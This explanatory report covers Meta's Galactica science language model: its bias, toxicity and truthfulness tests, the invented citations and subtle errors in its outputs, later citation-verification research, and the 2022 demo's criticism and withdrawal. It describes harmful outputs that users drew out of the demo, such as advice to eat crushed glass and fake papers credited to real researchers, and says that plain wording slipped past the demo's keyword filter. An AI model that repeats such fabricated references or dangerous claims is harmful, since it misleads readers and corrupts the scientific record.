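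A program could have caught many invented titles by looking them up. The team had already built an index of all the references for its retrieval comparison, but the paper describes no step that checks generated citations against it.

### Bias, toxicity and truthfulness

The team's safety tests dealt mainly with stereotypes and offensive language. One test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine characteristics, such as race, religion and age. One sentence in each pair is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so an unbiased model would score 50. Galactica 120B scored 60.5, compared with 67.2 for GPT-3 and 69.5 for OPT. It scored close to 50 on nationality (51.6) and gender (51.9), but 77.4 on sexual orientation, and it did worse than both other models on age.

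StereoSet adds an unrelated sentence to each pair of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, to check that the model can also tell sensible text from nonsense. The combined score, where 100 is ideal, was 65.6 for Galactica, 60.8 for GPT-3 and 60.0 for OPT. GPT-3 was slightly better at recognising sensible text, but Galactica scored higher overall because it favoured stereotypes less.

To test toxicity, the team generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and rated them with an automatic classifier. Galactica's continuations were much less toxic than those of the other models, even after offensive prompts. This is plausible for a model trained mostly on papers; Taylor and colleagues noted that OPT's training data included Reddit. But 20 tokens is only about one sentence, and the team wanted Galactica to write whole articles. The test also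 measured only offensive wording, so a false or dangerous claim in polite academic prose would score well.

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods, using 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. In the multiple-choice version, Galactica 120B chose the true answer 26% of the time, ahead of OPT (21%) and BLOOM (19%). The Galactica team described this as still low and concluded that poor training data could not be the only reason language models struggle with the test. This suggests that curating the training corpus is not enough to make a model truthful.

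### The sample articles

None of these tests measured the accuracy of Galactica's longer texts. The appendix includes a Wikipedia-style article on multi-head attention (a component of the transformer), part of a literature survey on self-supervised learning, and part of some lecture notes on Hartree–Fock theory, a method for approximating the energy of systems with many electrons. Taylor and colleagues did not report how many errors these texts contained, and they did not test a larger sample. They also used Galactica to help write the paper, including its abstract and conclusion, and to recommend missing citations.

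The survey cites "Caruana, 2017" for multi-task learning, in which a model learns several related tasks together. Caruana described the technique in *Multitask Learning* (1997). The surname and subject are right, so a reader could still find the paper. Galactica's citation format contained only a title and a surname, so the citation tests would not have caught the wrong year. It's unclear where that year came from, because the format had no place for one and the team did not explain how years got into the sample texts.

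A more substantial problem is that the survey presents multi-task learning as a form of self-supervised learning, which it defines as learning from labels generated automatically from unlabelled data. Caruana's multi-task learning uses the training signals of related tasks, which don't have to come from unlabelled data.

The lecture notes describe the repulsion between electrons in Hartree–Fock theory as a classical interaction between two distributions of charge. This leaves out the exchange energy, a quantum effect that distinguishes Hartree–Fock from the earlier Hartree method. A student new to the subject would be unlikely to notice the omission. Three samples are too few to establish an error rate, but they contain the kind of mistake that neither a toxicity classifier nor a citation test would find.

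### The limitations the team stated

The Galactica paper lists six limitations. Four are the restricted corpus, the lack of information about molecular geometry, and two missing experiments: one to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the scientific text, and one to compare prompt pre-training with instruction tuning. The team also advised against using Galactica for general knowledge, although the 120B model correctly named the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah. Finally, the team noted that Galactica's citations were biased towards popular papers and that the model therefore "likely requires augmentation" before production use.

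The paper's list of limitations does not include hallucination. The team discussed it elsewhere, in comparing retrieval with storing knowledge in parameters and in explaining its choice of citation format. Under future work, it wrote that "we need assurances that their generations are correct and factual", and called a verification layer critical for production use. The paper therefore disclosed the problem, but someone who read only the limitations would have learned about popularity bias in citations without learning that the model could cite papers that don't exist.

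The model card on Hugging Face states the limitations much more plainly. The team wrote there that Galactica is "often prone to hallucination", that a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent this, and that the problem is worse for less popular and less cited concepts, as the appendix experiment had found. They added that truthful output is not guaranteed and cautioned against using the model in production without safeguards. The same card proposed Galactica as a new way to discover academic literature. The public demo also carried warnings.

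### Retrieval and verification since 2022

In *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review*, Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues (2024) noted that Galactica had invented citations, and built a system that searches for papers first and then writes a review from their abstracts. Giving the model a plan of which papers to cite, and where, reduced invented references by 18–26% compared with simpler methods.

*OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system that finds relevant passages in 45 million open-access papers and uses them to write its answers. In the paper's evaluation, OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, without retrieval, hallucinated citations 78–90% of the time. When the work appeared in Nature in February 2026, the researchers nevertheless cautioned that language models cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to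 Nature Asia (2026).

Models with a search function can still make up sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by ten systems, most of them models with web search. They counted an address as hallucinated if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it. The rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which searches in several steps and writes a long report. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5%.

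Rao and colleagues suspected that some systems blend parts of the pages they retrieve into web addresses that look real, while others may cite only pages they have visited. The researchers could not confirm this without access to the systems' internal workings. If they are right, the remaining errors resemble Galactica's because the model writes a reference from patterns instead of copying it from a record.

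In experiments, verification worked well for three models that could test web addresses with a small program and correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

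A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *BizSage* (2026), by the developers of the research system of that name, checked the citations in twenty literature surveys from each of several systems. It found no invented papers among BizSage's 894 citations, two among EvoScientist's and five among InternAgent-1.5's. But about 40% of InternAgent-1.5's valid citations came from unrelated fields, an error that checking only whether a paper exists cannot detect.

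Retrieval also misses papers. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the best search method had only an abstract to work from, and its top 100 results included at most 9.8% of the papers that authors had cited. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked deep research agents to find the studies behind an expert review of how calcium binds to a heart protein. The agents either missed references or hallucinated them. When the researchers supplied the 18 articles and a detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 reported 95.7% of the expected values and experimental conditions correctly. Comparing answers from several models also exposed errors in the experts' dataset.

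Invented references have spread into published work. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in The Lancet that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers and showed that the problem grew from 2023 onwards. Another study it covers estimated that about 147,000 hallucinated citations may have appeared in 2025 across four large collections of papers. The software tools available for catching them use different approaches and vary in how well they work.

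## The public demo: claims, warnings, outputs and withdrawal

Many people first encountered Galactica on a public website, without having read the model card or the paper's appendices. They could type a request and get back a document that looked like scientific writing.

### Launch and closing dates

The Papers with Code team announced Galactica and opened the demo on Tuesday 15 November 2022. Taylor and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv the next day. Meta took the demo down on Thursday 17 November, early in the morning, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*.

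News reports say that the demo lasted two days or three, and both figures fit a demo that opened on Tuesday 15 November and closed on Thursday 17 November. CNET's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers* (2022) says "Shut Down After 2 Days" in its headline, which is the time between those dates. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) gives 17 November as the closing date but says Galactica lasted three days, which fits if Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday each count as a day. Michael Black, the critic whom many reports quoted, posted his criticism on 17 November, so much of the argument took place while the demo was closing or after it had closed.

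### What the launch promised

The announcement, a tweet reproduced in full in *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean* (Greene, 2022), listed five abilities: summarising academic literature, solving mathematics problems, generating Wiki articles, writing scientific code, and annotating molecules and proteins. On the demo site, the team called the model "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called another claim, that "Galactica will generate a paper", an exaggeration of what the model could do.

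The team had tested some of these abilities much more thoroughly than others.

| Advertised ability | What the team had tested |
|---|---|
| Summarising academic literature | Questions about single abstracts, and citation prediction; no test of summaries |
| Solving mathematics problems | Multiple-choice and competition problems; about four in five competition answers were wrong |
| Writing encyclopedia articles | One sample in the appendix, with no count of its errors |
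| Writing scientific code | Multiple-choice questions on computer science; no test of the programs it wrote |
| Annotating molecules and proteins | Names of compounds and keywords for proteins; poor results on unfamiliar proteins |

The demo's main attraction was its ability to generate whole documents, but the team had not measured their accuracy. The tweet presented all five abilities the same way, so readers could not tell which were supported by evidence.

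Omar Sanseviero of Hugging Face (osanseviero, 2022) praised Meta for releasing the models and offering a demo. But Sanseviero thought the announcement confused research with a finished product, and that talk of "solving" information overload would lead to misuse.

### What users saw

Visitors could ask for literature reviews, encyclopedia articles, lecture notes and answers to questions. AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* reported that every output had a line of small print beneath it: "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." Sanseviero wanted clearer disclaimers, a page that looked less like a real paper, some way to identify machine-written text later, and a way for users to flag false or toxic output.

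Because Galactica was close to a base model, a user who typed in the title of an encyclopedia article usually got an article under that title, whether or not its subject existed. Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, told Interconnects in 2024 that many people had exploited this by entering malicious titles. Others used it for jokes, such as a theorem on finding a girlfriend.

Taylor also disclosed that the team had raised the model's temperature to 0.7 for the demo. Temperature controls how often a language model picks a less likely token instead of the most likely one. The team chose the higher setting because the text read better, although it made citations less accurate. One wrong token in a title could turn a real paper into one that doesn't exist. The citation scores in the Galactica paper therefore probably overstate how accurately the demo cited sources.

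The website also had a query filter. Vice reported that the computer scientist Willie Agnew found that requests for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing. This filter was separate from the ones the team had applied to the training data, and it blocked requests regardless of what the model had learned. The medical papers used in training, for example, must have contained a great deal about AIDS.

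Sanseviero complained that the filter erased minorities and that Meta had not explained how it worked. Taylor later confirmed to Interconnects that the team had blocked certain words, and said that the false positives caused their own backlash. The filter was also easy to get past, because blocking words did little to stop offensive claims in ordinary vocabulary. Greene found that the demo rejected "AIDS" but would write that white people were "the only race that has a history of civilization".

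### Documented outputs

Black, who directs the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tested Galactica on subjects he knew. He asked about estimating realistic 3D avatars of clothed people from a single image or video. According to AI Business, the model offered a paper and a software repository by Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. Neither existed. In another test it produced an abstract for an imaginary paper by Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google. One would expect such errors from the citation experiments.

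Errors in factual articles were less obvious. The psychologist Gary Marcus estimated that 85% of a Wikipedia-style article about himself was false, though plausibly phrased, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Asked whether vaccines cause autism, Galactica said no, then yes, then no again, as Kozminski University's *Meta’s largest AI model shut down after 2 days* (2022) reported. The researchers Aaron Snoswell and Jean Burgess found subtler errors when they asked about their own fields. The model used the right terms but confused the details of related algorithms, they wrote in The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*.

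Some users deliberately sought harmful text. Greene obtained papers and encyclopedia entries on the benefits of suicide, antisemitism and eating crushed glass. The text on crushed glass recommended eating it for weight loss, claiming that the body needs a daily allowance of "dietary silicon". Nutrition researchers do study dietary silicon, which makes the advice sound better founded than it is.

On the evening of the launch, users of the forum MetaFilter were already sharing invented studies in the thread *Next Into the AI Woodchipper* (2022), including a pilot study on using hamsters to test lasers meant for destroying bridges and power lines.

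People chose these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how often the demo failed. Greene wrote that everything it produced was demonstrably wrong, which is hard to believe of a model that could recall two-thirds of a list of popular equations. Black's test was small and informal, but it is more informative because he asked ordinary questions in his own field. He reported that every answer was wrong or biased.

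LeCun and other defenders dismissed many of the prompts as misuse. Janelle Shane answered that argument on her blog, AI Weirdness. She had asked Galactica absurd questions, such as how many giraffes had flown to the Moon, and got confident numbers. She argued that people have to name what they are searching for, and that a tool that returns results whether or not the thing exists is a poor research tool. She also tried questions she might plausibly ask in her own research. Galactica gave the record output of a room-temperature microwave laser as about 11 watts, which she estimated was a billion times too high. It also gave the number of Pluto flybys by the New Horizons spacecraft as 17, when there had been one. Shane missed Meta's demo and used a smaller version of the model hosted by Hugging Face, so the full-sized model may have done better on the factual questions.

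### The criticism: false text in the scientific record

Black's main worry was that people would copy the text into real submissions, where he expected it to be hard to detect and to influence how people think. He also expected Pumarola and Alldieck to receive citations for papers they had never written, and other authors to repeat those citations in real papers. Black called this an era of "deep scientific fakes". He thought Galactica was an interesting research project, but dangerous and of no use even as a writing aid.

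Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected that Meta had presented the model as a place to get facts. He told CNET that it behaved like a game in which someone writes half a sentence and autocomplete finishes the story. The linguist Emily Bender, at the same university, argued more generally that language models have no access to truth, only to information about how word forms are distributed in their training data. She found it "entirely predictable" that Galactica would write fluent falsehoods.

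Bender is right that the training objective rewards a likely continuation whether or not it is true. But true statements are often likely ones in a scientific corpus, and Galactica scored well above guessing on many tasks, so the argument doesn't show that its answers were no better than chance. It better explains why nothing in an answer's wording revealed its errors.

Dan Hendrycks, who led the creation of the MMLU and MATH tests, told CNET that Meta should add filters against misuse and that researchers should probe models for such hazards before releasing them. He also said that Meta's AI division had no safety team, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

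### LeCun's defence and Ng's position

LeCun replied that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product. He compared it to a driving assistant, saying it was a convenience for writers, who would still have to think for themselves. He wrote that real articles would continue to contain new and interesting science, including those written with Galactica's help. He told Greene that academics and journalists have the job of seeking the truth and avoiding being fooled. He also told Greene to read the paper's section on toxicity and bias, but a politely worded academic article recommending crushed glass could pass the toxicity test described there.

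Andrew Ng (2022), the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, supported the researchers in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* and called their technical work impressive. But he saw a risk of large-scale fakery, and would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. He also asked for less vitriol. Ng thought distrust of Meta explained part of the reaction, since Stability AI had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and received little criticism. He considered it reasonable to hold a large company to a higher standard.

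LeCun's defence depends on how well the warnings worked. They could have worked fairly well for invented references, because a user who took them seriously could search for the title and find out within a minute that the paper didn't exist. Errors in explanations are harder to catch, and the warning didn't help users find them because it was the same under correct and false articles. Snoswell and Burgess pointed out that if only a subject expert can check the output, Galactica has no use as an explanatory tool. They allowed that it might serve as a fancy autocomplete for people already competent in the subject.

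The driving comparison has the same weakness, because a driver can see the road and take over, while a student reading about an unfamiliar theory can't see the model's mistakes. LeCun was therefore defending a drafting aid for experts, which is narrower than the new way to reach scientific knowledge that the launch had promised.

A warning on a website also does not help people who see the text elsewhere, such as the reviewers and readers of a manuscript into which a user has pasted a paragraph. This was Black's original concern, and only a mark in the text itself or a check by the journal would have addressed it.

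Later counts of fabricated references in biomedical papers show that Black's prediction about false citations has partly come true. These references began to increase in 2023, after the demo had closed and general chatbots had become popular. The Decoder had anticipated this in November 2022. It noted that researchers might turn to ordinary language models even less accurate than Galactica, and doubted that stopping the project would solve the problem.

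### The withdrawal and the weights

After the demo closed, LeCun tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" According to Gizmodo, he said the team took the demo down because they were "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". A Meta spokesperson called Galactica a research experiment that was "not a source of truth" and had "no product plans".

After the demo went offline, Meta and Papers with Code left the models available to researchers who wanted to work with them or reproduce the paper's results, and Shane ran her tests on one of them. The withdrawal made Galactica harder to use for people who couldn't run a model themselves, and it also removed the website's warnings and query filter. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer could still generate the same kinds of text.

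Taylor and colleagues wrote that they "open source the model for the benefit of the scientific community", and the press repeated the description. But Meta released the weights under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, which let a university group study and adapt Galactica but forbade commercial use, such as building a product on it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't accept a ban on commercial use. Sanseviero put an asterisk after "Open Source" when praising the release, and suggested a different type of licence, OpenRAIL, which sets conditions on how people may use a model.

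### Later accounts by Meta and Taylor

A year after the launch, Taylor gave his own explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his blog and dated 15 November 2023 (Willison, 2023). Taylor wrote that eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth of the number on other language-model teams. They were overstretched and "lost situational awareness" by releasing a demo of a base model "without checks". They had assumed good faith and thought four disclaimers about hallucination would be enough for people to see what the model could do.

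The team also wanted to learn what scientists would ask a language model, because real queries would be useful for later training. Journalists instead asked about things outside the model's field, and Taylor conceded that "we should have known better". In 2024 he told Interconnects that the demo was a gamble by a small team that wanted to be first. They knew people might not be ready for it, especially under Meta's name. He still thought the criticism was overblown.

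Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, gave the company's account in the same month as Taylor's first one. She told VentureBeat that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" with a low-key release, and that Meta was surprised when people treated it as a product for writing their papers. She said Meta had "probably misjudged" the expectations and should have published a guide to responsible use. She also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models. The paper offers little support for this, because it doesn't compare how often models invented things in longer texts.

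Taylor's recollections also cast some doubt on the claim that there were no product plans. He told Interconnects that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, a website where researchers write papers together, to add Galactica to the site as a "co-pilot" that would suggest text and citations. Pineau and the spokesperson may have meant that Meta had no plans to sell Galactica itself, but the Overleaf plan was close to the use that Pineau said people had wrongly expected.

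The reason for the withdrawal is not entirely settled either. LeCun blamed abuse of the team, while Pineau said Meta wanted to make sure nobody was misled into using the model. Taylor hinted in 2024 at "true reasons" that would astonish people, but said he wasn't sure he could discuss them.

The episode affected Meta's next release. When the company introduced its Llama models in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. Asked why, LeCun said that people had thrown "vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone. Someone leaked the Llama weights about a week later.

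In a 2026 conference talk, Ross Taylor put more of the blame on the lack of further training. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) compared Galactica with ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched two weeks later, on 30 November 2022. Taylor argued that both started from good base models, but that OpenAI had also trained its model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards answers that people prefer. He concluded that "a good base model is not enough". He noted that OpenAI had already published strong evidence for this kind of training earlier in 2022, and that his own team might have paid more attention to it.

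He called the two launches a kind of natural experiment, but they differed in more than training. ChatGPT had a chat interface and came from a company without Meta's history, and OpenAI didn't present it as a source of scientific knowledge. In 2024 Taylor himself had doubted that human feedback would have saved Galactica, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election. ChatGPT also stated falsehoods confidently from the start, as VentureBeat pointed out, and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.
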